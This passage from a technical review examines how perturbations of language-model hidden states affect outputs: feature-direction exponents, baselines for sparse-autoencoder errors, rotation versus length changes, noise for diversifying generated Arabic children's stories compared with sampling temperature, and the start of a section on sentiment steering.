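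When *p* = 2, the curve is an ordinary ellipse, and the model responds only to the overall size of the perturbation after each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. A larger *p* makes the curve more like a rectangle, so a perturbation that mixes the two directions needs a larger scaled size to leave the plateau than one along a single direction. As *p* approaches infinity, the perturbation leaves the plateau only when one component reaches its own threshold, however close the other is to its own.

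| Type of direction | Mean *p* | 95% interval for the mean | Median *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Top features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Optimised for a large effect (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Averaged differences between random real states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

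Sparse autoencoders are explained below. Principal components are the directions along which hidden states vary most. The averaged differences are the strictest control, because they are computed from real hidden states in the same way as the contrastive directions but don't correspond to any concept.

An exponent of 2.3 is a small effect. If two directions are equally sensitive, so that *s*₁ = *s*₂ = *s*, an even mixture of size *m* has a component of *m*/√2 along each. Putting this into the equation gives

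2 · (*m*/(√2 · *s*))^*p* = 1, so *m* = 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) · *s*

For *p* = 2, the mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as the pure directions. For *p* = 2.3, it has to be about 5% larger, so if each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture breaks it at about 31.5 degrees. A mixture of *n* equally sensitive directions has to be *n*^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large as a pure direction. Nobody has tested a push spread evenly over 4,096 directions, but if the same rule held with *p* = 2.3, it would have to be only about 1.7 times as large.

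The exponent is separate from the model's sensitivity to each direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions, but sensitivities differed too much, by up to a factor of about 70 when they measured the response by KL divergence. They instead divided each component by its own direction's threshold, which removes these differences from the fit.

Values of *p* above 2 are of theoretical interest because superposition requires a response that can single out more features from their mixtures than the hidden state has dimensions. A response with *p* = 2 can't do this because it is a quadratic function of the perturbation, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the hidden state has dimensions.

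The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, at later layers, with other measures of the response, and when the perturbation added a vector instead of rotating the representation. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually tilted the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from 2.4 to 2.0. They also tested a small artificial network whose true features they knew. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The value of 2.3 in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of directions with a stronger effect, but the artificial network is too unlike a language model for its numbers to be strong evidence.

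This is fairly good evidence that the later layers respond more to some concept directions than to their mixtures. The evidence from the MELBO directions is weaker, because the interval nearly reaches 2 and the method selects directions for their large effects. A high exponent also may not reliably identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that *p* > 2 is probably necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

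A direction that matters for one input may also be irrelevant for another. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after a rewording meant to leave the task unchanged. While the model processed the reworded question, they pushed the attention output at layer 54 for the last token towards its value for the original wording. This corrected 16 of 37 failures. Random pushes of the same size corrected none in 148 attempts. Pushes taken from other questions with the same correct letter corrected 10 in 148, so a question's own direction did more than make a particular letter more likely.

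Hu and colleagues chose this intervention after an earlier version showed no clear benefit across all questions, but they settled on it before testing it on new questions. They also found no universal direction of failure. Of 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so under only one of four orderings of the answer options. The method can't serve as a general repair because each corrective direction comes from running the model on the original wording.

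### Random compared with what?

The choice of random baseline matters a great deal in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to approximate a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here *b* is a fixed vector, each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction in the current state. Most strengths are zero. Researchers treat the dictionary's directions, also called latents, as candidate feature directions. The approximation is never exact, so replacing a hidden state with its SAE reconstruction also perturbs the model.

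In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that this replacement changed GPT-2's next-token probabilities much more than moving the hidden state the same distance in a random direction. The errors looked pathological, as if SAEs were systematically losing something the model needed. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) examined whether the comparison was fair.

Gurnee's random directions were isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely. Real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so most of the length of an isotropic perturbation lies along directions in which real states hardly differ. High-variation directions also seem to matter more. In ten instruction-tuned models, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* set aside the direction of the predicted token and scrambled the hidden state within the 12 remaining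 dimensions along which prompts differed most. This changed the kind of response, for example from a story to an analysis of grammar, in 42.3% of outputs, compared with 1.5% for 12 random dimensions. Scrambling the high-variation dimensions was probably also a larger perturbation, because they usually account for more of the state's length.

A fairer baseline therefore uses artificial states with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel had already done this for GPT-2, but their comparison had another problem. They pushed the original state *x* towards an artificial state *y*, and this direction, *y* − *x*, partly erases *x*. If *x* and *y* are equally long and at right angles, the component of the push that points directly against *x* is 71% of the push's length. A push along an SAE feature direction does not necessarily subtract any of *x*.

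Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two artificial states, *y*₁ − *y*₂, neither of which was the state they were perturbing. They also tried the difference between two real states. They perturbed the hidden states entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small for about two million tokens and measured the average KL divergence. Both new baselines changed the output more than isotropic noise did, but less than directions that subtracted the original state.

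This also undermined Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier finding that GPT-2 responded sooner to a push towards another real state than to one towards an artificial state. That finding had suggested that real states differ along meaningful directions, but without the subtraction, the two kinds of push had almost the same effect. The later superellipse experiments avoid the problem because every rotation by a given angle shrinks the original state by the same factor.

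The SAE errors no longer looked pathological when compared with the new baselines. At layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as covariance-matched noise. At other layers their effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain the variation. Gurnee's measurement was therefore right, but most of the anomaly came from comparing the errors with isotropic noise.

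An SAE's errors depend on the hidden state, so no random baseline fully resembles them. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original hidden state predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. The size of an error can also be misleading. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a standard SAE's reconstructions of the longest quarter of hidden states were 9.5 times as long as the originals. If such a reconstruction points in roughly the right direction, the next normalisation removes most of the error, but later layers' contributions then count for much less relative to the inflated state.

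### Are SAE directions special?

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed hidden states along the directions in SAE dictionaries. These directions always changed GPT-2's output more than isotropic noise did, but only some SAEs' directions changed it more than covariance-matched noise did. Directions from sparser SAEs, which use fewer directions per state, had larger effects. Sparser SAEs might find better features, but in a longer write-up, Daniel Lee (2024) raises the simpler possibility that their directions line up better with those along which hidden states vary most.

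The directions of end-to-end SAEs did not have stronger effects than those of ordinary SAEs, and the purest end-to-end version had the weakest. End-to-end SAEs were expected to do better because they learn to preserve the model's output instead of only approximating its hidden states. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the purest version's directions are closer to isotropic. SAE directions can also vary from one training run to the next. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, with limited training compute, SAEs can appear to have finished learning to reconstruct hidden states while their dictionary directions are still hardly reproducible. Results for one SAE's directions may therefore be of little use in predicting those for another's.

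If hidden states were sums of SAE directions with no further structure, one could build a realistic state by adding some directions together. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tests this by pushing a real early-layer state towards a target in small steps and recording where the final layer's state changes fastest. On average, the fastest change came after a push of length 20.6 when the target was another real state, and 26.2 when it was an artificial state with matched covariance. A typical hidden state had a length of about 56.

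Targets made of SAE directions fell in between. One recipe replaced each active direction in a real state with another that was active about equally often, and its targets gave 24.8. Another recipe also preserved how closely the original directions aligned with the strongest one, and its targets gave 21.7, close to the value for real states. This suggests that the arrangement of directions matters as well as their number and strength.

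But the targets were at different distances from the starting state. When the experimenters measured progress as a fraction of the distance to the target, the fastest change came 52% of the way to real states, 56% for the careful recipe, 57% for the simpler recipe and 65% for covariance-matched states. It came at 55% for targets made from randomly chosen SAE directions, so the careful recipe lost its advantage on this measure. The weak plateaus around synthetic states, mentioned in the previous section, are better evidence against an unstructured sum. Even the states built with the careful recipe had plateaus only about as wide as those of the covariance-matched states.

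### Direction or length?

A perturbation can also change a hidden state's length without changing its direction. Since each attention and MLP step normalises its input, changes of length should do less harm than rotations. A fair test of this has to compare rotations and changes of length that are the same size.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, did this by fixing the distance δ between the original and perturbed states. To change the length, they multiplied *h* by 1 + δ/|*h*| or 1 − δ/|*h*|, chosen at random. To change the direction, they rotated *h* by the angle θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2|*h*|²)) towards a random perpendicular direction. They applied one of these changes to every token at layers 8 to 15 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M and measured the increase in loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Hidden states at these layers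 typically had lengths of 15 to 25, so the table gives the rotation for a state of length 20.

| Distance δ | Rotation of a state of length 20 | Added loss, change of length | Added loss, rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3° | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 6° | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 14° | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 29° | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 60° | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

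At the smallest distance, rotation raised perplexity by about 44%, while changing the length raised it by about 1%. The ratio falls at larger distances partly because the damage from rotation is already near its maximum. The last row is also an extreme case for length, since shortening a state of length 20 by 20 reduces it to zero.

Rotations of 3 degrees may have done so much harm here because errors could accumulate over eight layers and spread through attention. GPT-2 tolerated a rotation of about 40 degrees, but that rotation affected only one token at one layer. For δ = 5, eight independent changes would add up to a distance of √8 × 5 ≈ 14. By layer 15, the changes of length had moved the state by 12.7, close to this estimate, but the rotations had moved it by 35.9. The network seems to have amplified the rotations about two and a half times over these layers.

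Vardhan and Teja found the opposite pattern for grammar. They tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence with correct subject–verb agreement than to an incorrect version. Accuracy was 89.5% without perturbation. At δ = 5, it fell to 69.1% after changes of length but only to 87.9% after rotations, even though the rotations increased the loss much more.

They propose that a hidden state's length carries information about its word's position in the sentence structure, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between length and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree was 0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Randomly changing the lengths reduced this correlation, but it would reduce their correlation with anything. The result might also come from the test itself. If the two sentences of a pair received different random changes of length, one could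 become less probable for reasons unrelated to grammar, whereas random rotations might damage both about equally.

Rotations also did more damage than changes of length in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, by factors of 56.8 and 32.7 at δ = 2. In TinyLlama-1.1B, however, changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suggest that this is due to the type of normalisation. Pythia and OPT use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling them, while TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, which only rescales. But both types discard length, so this difference may not explain the result. Another possible explanation is that TinyLlama's hidden states are much shorter than Pythia's. The same δ would then be a much larger relative change, and shortening a state by that amount could nearly erase it or even reverse it.

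*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* also counts against the RMSNorm explanation, since all ten of its instruction-tuned models use RMSNorm. It divides the hidden state into a small part, which contains the predicted token and the main differences between prompts, and a remainder, which spans almost all the dimensions. At an early layer, scrambling the remainder's direction while keeping its length produced an average KL divergence of 2.85. Halving its length produced 0.047, about a sixtieth as much. When the models generated text, 6.1% of outputs were unchanged after scrambling and 38.8% after halving.

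But the scrambling was also about 2.8 times as large a perturbation as the halving. Scrambling makes the remainder nearly perpendicular to its old direction, which moves it by about √2 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times its length. If KL divergence grew with the square of the perturbation, the difference in size would explain a factor of 8 and leave a factor of about 7.5 for direction. The square rule is unreliable for changes this large, so this correction is only rough.

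The length of a hidden state seems to matter most when its direction has already changed a lot. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear classifiers to detect concepts such as truthfulness and toxicity in the hidden states of seven models. The classifiers did almost as well when every state had the same length, and were close to chance when given only the length. But when the researchers rotated hidden states to within about 46 degrees of a concept direction, lengthening them by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect.

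They suggest that the extra length leaves more room for other information. At this angle, the part of the state that does not point towards the concept is only 71% as long as the original state. Lengthening the whole state by 20% raises this to 86%, so the other information keeps more of its weight relative to what later layers add.

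## How do the quality and diversity of generated text change?

Noise in the hidden states usually makes a set of generated texts more varied, and in many models it also makes them worse. The most detailed study, of short Arabic stories, found one kind of noise that never led to collapse. The evidence that it works better than a well-chosen sampling temperature is weak.

### From a shifted probability to a different text

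If a program always picks the most probable token, a perturbation changes the choice only if it raises another token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. When "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, the gap is log(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29. When the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the next most probable token 0.005, the gap is about 5.3. Small perturbations therefore change tokens mostly where the top two are almost equally probable.

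The new token then becomes part of the context for everything that follows, and an autoregressive model can't revise it (some diffusion models finalize their tokens later). If each token has a 1% chance of changing, only about 13% of 200-token texts (0.99²⁰⁰) stay identical, and the first change comes, on average, at about the hundredth token. Even with a 0.1% chance per token, about 18% of the texts change.

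A tiny perturbation can cause this. Suppose it moves one percentage point of probability from "all" to "the", and the program samples tokens using the same random numbers with and without the perturbation. At least 1% of the draws then differ, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00026. Token divergences add up over a text, so 200 shifts of this size give a total of about 0.05. Someone who saw a single text and knew both sets of probabilities could then guess correctly whether the model was perturbed at most 58% of the time.

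A perturbation can change most of the individual texts a model writes while leaving their overall range almost the same. The changed texts are not necessarily worse than the originals or, as a group, more varied. Noise increases diversity only if it changes how probable whole texts are, for example by making unusual plots more likely.

### Measuring diversity and quality

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced, estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. For *n* texts, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the similarities between these vectors go into an *n* × *n* matrix with ones on the diagonal. Dividing the matrix by *n* gives eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ that add up to one, and the score is

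exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and equals the number of texts if they have nothing in common. For 50 stories, it would be about 7.2 if every pair had a similarity of 0.65, and about 9.0 if every pair had a similarity of 0.60. Khalid and colleagues describe the score as measuring spread over predefined categories, but it can be computed from the similarities alone.

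Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation metric that compares the short word sequences in one text with those in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each story against all the others and averages the results. One minus this average measures lexical diversity. Two stories with the same plot in different words count as diverse by this measure, but a good embedding model should give them similar embeddings.

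Both measures can give failed text a high score. Diversity goes up if collapse produces different gibberish each time, and down if it produces the same repeated word each time. The highest Vendi score that Khalid and colleagues report for the model ALLaM, 9.51, came from a condition in which 28% of the stories collapsed and the average quality was 2.55 out of 10. Leaving out the collapsed stories doesn't fully solve this, because the remaining ones are an unrepresentative sample.

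Quality scores are also hard to compare for conditions in which many stories collapsed, though conditions without collapses aren't affected. The judge, GPT-5.3 Chat, was told to give a collapsed story zero for everything, but the published averages don't always fit this. In one high-temperature condition, half of Phi-4-mini's stories collapsed, and the average quality was 2.59 with a standard deviation of 1.51. If half the scores had been zero, the standard deviation would have been at least 2.59.

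### Noise in Arabic children's stories

Khalid and colleagues needed many different short stories that all followed the rules of a reading test for young children. They gave five small models the same prompt and generated 50 stories per model in each of seven conditions. The baseline was ordinary sampling at temperature 1. Two conditions used a temperature of 1.8; one sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens (top-k), and the other only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reached 0.9 (top-p). The other four added noise to the hidden states.

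The first section describes three of these four: embedding noise, attention-output noise and residual-stream noise. The fourth, adaptive attention noise, multiplies the attention-output noise by the average across heads of each head's largest attention weight. The noise is therefore strongest when attention concentrates on a few tokens, which Khalid and colleagues take as a sign that the model is about to repeat itself.

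Noise was added to the residual stream after the prompt, starting at 0.175 times the typical RMS and fading to zero along a cosine curve as the story went on. This was meant to vary the early choices of character and setting, then let the model finish the story without noise. Other researchers have found that noise in hidden states can weaken a model's instruction-following and safety behaviour.

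The judge classified the following percentages of stories as collapsed:

| Condition | ALLaM 7B | AceGPT 8B | Fanar 9B | Jais 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High temperature, top-k | 0 | 84 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| High temperature, top-p | 4 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Embedding noise | 22 | 0 | 22 | 2 | 100 |
| Attention noise | 28 | 0 | 34 | 4 | 44 |
| Adaptive attention noise | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
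| Residual noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Residual noise never led to collapse, although 50 stories per model can't rule out a rate of a few per cent. The models in the table also seem to differ in which conditions make them collapse, not just in how fragile they are overall. AceGPT collapsed in most high-temperature stories but in none of those generated with noise. Fanar almost never collapsed at high temperature but did so in many stories under embedding and attention noise.

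The next table compares the baseline with residual noise. The last column is the average number of rules broken per story, out of seven. The rules include staying within 60 words, using the present tense and featuring both a boy and a girl.

| Model | Vendi score | Lexical diversity | Quality (0–10) | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7.14 → 8.42 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 7.23 → 7.30 | 3.38 → 3.40 |
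| AceGPT 8B | 9.95 → 10.23 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 5.78 → 5.11 | 3.08 → 3.10 |
| Fanar 9B | 8.47 → 8.61 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 7.97 → 8.33 | 2.86 → 2.90 |
| Jais 8B | 4.71 → 7.09 | 0.76 → 0.93 | 8.08 → 6.97 | 2.74 → 3.20 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 → 11.64 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 4.64 → 3.67 | 3.16 → 3.94 |

The Vendi score rose in all five models, but the gains for Fanar and AceGPT were small. Khalid and colleagues tested the changes in quality and rule-breaking for statistical significance, but not the changes in diversity. Each Vendi score comes from a single set of 50 stories, so a second set might well reverse a gain of 0.14.

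Jais had the largest gain in diversity in the study, but also a significant loss of quality. The rank-biserial correlation was −0.43, which means that when noisy and baseline stories were paired at random, the noisy one was worse 43 percentage points more often than it was better. Khalid and colleagues see this loss as a trade-off for the gain in diversity.

They report no significant loss of quality in the other four models, but average quality fell by 0.67 in AceGPT and by 0.97 in Phi-4-mini. Based on the published standard deviations, the Phi-4-mini drop is about four standard errors, which would normally be strong evidence of a real difference. They found no significant difference among the Phi-4-mini conditions using a rank-based test (p = 0.12), perhaps because a minority of very bad stories pulled the average down. However, rule-breaking in Phi-4-mini rose significantly. ALLaM is therefore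 the only model with a sizeable gain in diversity and no sign of worse output.

The paper's numbers don't support its conclusion that adaptive attention noise also consistently improves diversity. In ALLaM the Vendi score rose only from 7.14 to 7.19, and in Fanar it fell from 8.47 to 8.10, with a significant loss of quality. The method prevented nearly all the collapses that came with ordinary attention noise, but this may just be because it adds less noise. Its noise multiplier is never above one, and there was no comparison with constant noise of the same average strength.

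### Was the noise equally large at every site?

Khalid and colleagues conclude that adding noise to the residual stream is reliable and adding it to the embeddings is risky. This would follow only if the noise was equally large relative to the activations at each site, and they report measuring the RMS only for the residual stream. Embeddings are often much smaller than the hidden states in the middle of a network. If the embeddings in some model had a tenth of the residual stream's typical RMS, noise of 0.175 times that typical RMS would be 1.75 times as large as the embeddings.

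This could explain why every Phi-4-mini story collapsed under embedding noise. Khalid and colleagues suggest instead that the model's Arabic embeddings are fragile because it saw little Arabic in training. They report that nearly every story still collapsed with a multiplier smaller than 0.175. That is consistent with their explanation, but it could also happen if the original noise was far too large.

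The result for attention noise is harder to explain. Noise in the attention output goes straight into the residual stream, so with the same σ it perturbs the stream as much as residual noise does, only half a layer earlier. That difference seems unlikely to raise the collapse rate from 0% to 34% in Fanar. The attention noise may have been larger, or may have entered at different layers.

Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*, found the opposite order when they scaled perturbations to the activations at each site. They tested Gemma 1.1 2B on TestEval, a benchmark in which a model writes 20 tests for a computer program. At the stronger of two settings, perturbing the residual stream left fewer than 30% of the tests free of syntax errors, while perturbing attention left about 80%. Tests written with attention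 perturbed ran about 33 to 40% of the program's lines, while those written with the residual stream perturbed ran almost none.

At the weaker setting, however, perturbing the residual stream gave about 31 to 34% coverage, similar to the stronger attention setting. The attention output is usually smaller than the residual stream it is added to, so a perturbation scaled to that output is also smaller relative to the stream. Much of the apparent difference between the sites may therefore come from the size of the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues used chosen directions at a single layer instead of noise, so their results don't directly contradict those of Khalid and colleagues. But they show that the ranking of sites can depend on how one scales the perturbation.

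### Would a better temperature do as well?

Temperature changes the final probabilities but not the hidden states. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines temperature *T* as replacing each probability *p* with *p*^(1/*T*) and rescaling the results to sum to one. *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more equal. At *T* = 1.8, the odds of "all" over "the" fall from 1.33 to 1.17. The odds of "all" over a token with a probability of 0.0001 fall from 4,400 to about 106, and a vocabulary contains many thousands of such tokens. Top-k and top-p sampling exclude most of them.

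*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) describes the usual trade-off, where lowering the temperature improves quality but reduces diversity. The size of this trade-off depends on the task. In *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025), diversity on a set of common-sense questions was already above 93% at a temperature of 0.5, and higher temperatures barely increased it but considerably reduced accuracy. The diversity measure counts repeated sequences of two to four words, so it may not detect answers that make the same point in different words.

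Khalid and colleagues tested only one high temperature, 1.8, and didn't tune it for each model. A temperature of 1.2 or 1.4 might have increased diversity without the collapses. They expect the ranking of the methods to hold after tuning, but their results for Jais, the model where noise increased diversity most, give some reason for doubt. High temperature with top-k sampling raised Jais's Vendi score from 4.71 to 6.37, about 70% of the gain from residual noise. It also raised quality slightly, from 8.08 to 8.18, whereas residual noise lowered it.

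Reading level is a stronger argument for noise. The judge placed ALLaM's and Fanar's baseline stories at a third-grade level. High temperature raised them to fifth or sixth grade, which is too hard for the test, while residual noise left them at third grade. Khalid and colleagues argue that raising the temperature favors unusual words as well as unusual plots. Still, a milder temperature might have raised the reading level less, and in Phi-4-mini, residual noise also raised it, from fourth to fifth grade.

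There is also a theoretical reason why noise might differ from temperature. Sampling from a softmax is equivalent to adding an independent random number (from a Gumbel distribution) to each logit and picking the highest total. If noise shifted every logit independently, with standard deviation *s* and a new draw for each token, it would add more randomness of much the same kind. Matching the variances gives an equivalent temperature of roughly √(1 + 6*s*²/π²), or 1.27 for *s* = 1. But noise in a hidden state shifts the logits of related tokens together, and later tokens can attend to the perturbed states. Noise might therefore push several sentences towards one topic, such as the sea, whereas temperature would only make each word less predictable. Nobody has shown that this is why the Arabic stories became more varied.

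*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proves that, among all ways of generating texts with a given amount of randomness, measured as entropy, applying temperature to whole texts gives the highest average log-probability under the original model. Noise can beat this method only if quality means something other than the model's own probability. In practice, programs apply temperature one token at a time, which isn't the same as applying it to whole texts, so noise could still do better than the usual method.

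Zhu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by adding random vectors at five temperatures. For the stronger vectors, the table gives the percentage of program lines that the tests covered.

| Temperature | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B, random vectors | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 1.1 2B, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.7 | 58.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 13.6 | 59.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 23.9 | 63.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
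| 0.8 | 37.1 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.7 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

For Gemma, random vectors made hardly any difference. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 without them gave 8.7%, more than any result with them. For Qwen, random vectors helped greatly at low temperatures, and at 0.2 they gave about the same coverage as ordinary sampling at 1.0. They still added 12 points at 1.0, but ordinary sampling had gained 23 points between 0.8 and 1.0 and might have improved further at higher temperatures, which Zhu and colleagues tested only for Gemma.

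Coverage depends on whether the tests run as well as on how diverse they are, since a test that doesn't run covers nothing. At a temperature of 0.2, only 8% of Qwen's tests were free of syntax errors without the vectors, compared with 18% with them. Part of the gain in coverage may have come from disrupting Qwen's tendency to write invalid tests.

When Qwen2.5-3B proposed scientific ideas, random vectors at a weaker setting again increased diversity mainly at low temperature. GPT-4.1 mini rated how much four ideas on the same keyword differed, from 0 to 10. The rating rose from 2.61 to 3.27 at a temperature of 0.2, but fell slightly from 4.83 to 4.79 at 1.0. At least in these tests, random perturbation mostly added variety that a higher temperature could also add.

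Zhu and colleagues' method did much better than random vectors. It generates several texts at once and, at every token, pushes their hidden states apart along mutually perpendicular directions. At a temperature of 1.0, this raised coverage to 34.8% for Gemma and 91.1% for Qwen. Independent noise doesn't coordinate the texts, so two of them can drift towards the same idea. Given the keyword "periodic table", ordinary sampling produced four proposals for an interactive app. The coordinated method proposed one app, an AI system for predicting reactions, a periodic table of quantum states, and a plan to use the table's structure to match genetic variations to medical treatments. The last idea is different from the others but makes little scientific sense.

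### Do the results hold for longer texts?

All the Arabic stories came from one prompt and had a limit of 60 words. In a longer text, errors have more time to build up, and it is less clear when the noise should fade. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested noise on English stories with a target length of 800 words, using 100 prompts from each of two collections and 30 responses per prompt. It added noise only to the embeddings of the prompt's special tokens, which mark things like the start of a turn. Diversity was one minus the average similarity between responses to the same prompt, as a percentage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o rated quality from 0 to 100.

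The table shows results with the noise switched on during generation. The first pair of columns is for models fine-tuned without noise. The second is for models fine-tuned, with noise, on a varied selection of answers to each prompt.

| Model and prompts | Diversity, no noise in training | Quality, no noise in training | Diversity, noise in training | Quality, noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
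| Qwen2.5-7B, WritingPrompts | 30.9 → 33.4 | 43.7 → 40.5 | 37.7 → 41.4 | 45.4 → 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BookMIA | 19.9 → 24.2 | 38.9 → 34.7 | 29.3 → 32.1 | 39.2 → 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WritingPrompts | 29.6 → 36.3 | 41.7 → 35.2 | 36.0 → 39.6 | 46.6 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BookMIA | 17.4 → 25.2 | 37.2 → 33.9 | 26.1 → 29.8 | 38.5 → 40.7 |

Without noise in training, diversity rose and quality fell in all four cases. This supports the finding that noise makes stories more varied, but not the hope that it does so without lowering quality. However, the noise entered through the prompt, which Khalid and colleagues deliberately did not perturb.

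Training with noise improved both the diversity and the quality of the generated text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to use the noise to choose between good answers. They argue that a model which commits to a different answer for each noise sample has the same expected loss as one that ignores the noise. This seems to be wrong, because the noise in training is independent of the correct answer. Suppose two answers are equally common. A model that ignores the noise and gives each a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If the model instead uses the noise to choose which answer gets 90% and which gets 10%, the average loss is 1.20, because the choice is wrong half the time. Training should therefore teach the model to ignore the noise.

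A simpler explanation for the gain in quality is that these models were fine-tuned only with noise on the special tokens, so removing the noise is itself a perturbation. Most of the gain in diversity came from the varied training answers. Qwen models trained on the same answers without noise scored 40.1 for diversity on WritingPrompts, compared with 41.4 for the full method, although their quality was much lower.

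Simple measures of text quality, such as counts of repeated words, can miss serious damage. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes an unusual model that generates vectors before turning them into words. Replacing half of each earlier vector with noise left repetition near zero and vocabulary varied, but the text changed subject. A passage about Indian civilisations became one about Mexico and wrongly placed the Grand Canyon there.

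### Randomness that a model knows from training

Randomness harms generated text much less when the model has learned to work with it. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) added randomness to the MLPs, which apply a simple function to each of their internal values. When a value was negative, the model used either ReLU or SiLU, chosen at random. ReLU turns negative values into zero, while SiLU turns them into small negative numbers, never below −0.28.

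Lomeli and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with an even, random mix of SiLU and ReLU. Its perplexity was 7.35 when the random choices continued during testing, compared with 7.20 for a model that used only SiLU throughout. When they instead used ReLU for every negative value, the first model's perplexity rose to 15.7, presumably because it had been trained with a mixture.

They also used the random choices to generate several answers to factual questions, and kept the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. This did better than temperature sampling on the Natural Questions dataset but worse on TriviaQA. Overall, they judged it slightly worse than SiLU with a tuned temperature.

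Khalid and colleagues were partly inspired by *Latent Paraphrasing* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which used noise to help a model learn new facts. Training on several paraphrases of a sentence helps a model remember the fact it contains, but writing the paraphrases takes a lot of resources. Kang and colleagues instead trained small networks to add noise in the early layers, so that the hidden states for one sentence would vary about as much as they do across its paraphrases. They also trained the networks to add little noise to names, because changing a name could change the fact. They then fine-tuned the language model with this noise and removed the noise for testing.

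On one set of questions about the new facts, Vicuna-7B fine-tuned without noise had an F1 score of 76.1. F1 here measures word overlap with the correct answers. Adding real paraphrases gave 80.5, and the learned noise gave 84.5. In a separate test on other questions, learned noise scored 91.9 and plain Gaussian noise 89.5, so most of the benefit may not depend on imitating paraphrases.

The main experiments in this work measured how well the model answered questions, not how varied its texts were. They show that a model can learn from noisy hidden states, but not that it can write well while the noise is present. Khalid and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as evidence that noise in hidden states produces more diverse meanings than paraphrasing does.

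## Does perturbation change the sentiment of generated text?

Shifting a model's hidden states along a direction that represents positive or negative sentiment changes the sentiment of the text it generates, but a large enough shift also lowers the quality of the text. Random noise probably has little effect on average sentiment as long as the text stays coherent, though hardly any studies have measured this directly.

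### Finding a sentiment direction

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a network with a pre-transformer design in which one entry of the hidden state tracked the sentiment of product reviews. The network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" when the researchers held this entry at +1 and complaints when they held it at −1, although one complaint began "Great little item."

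In transformers, researchers usually look for a direction instead of a single entry. They compute it in the same way as the contrastive directions described earlier:

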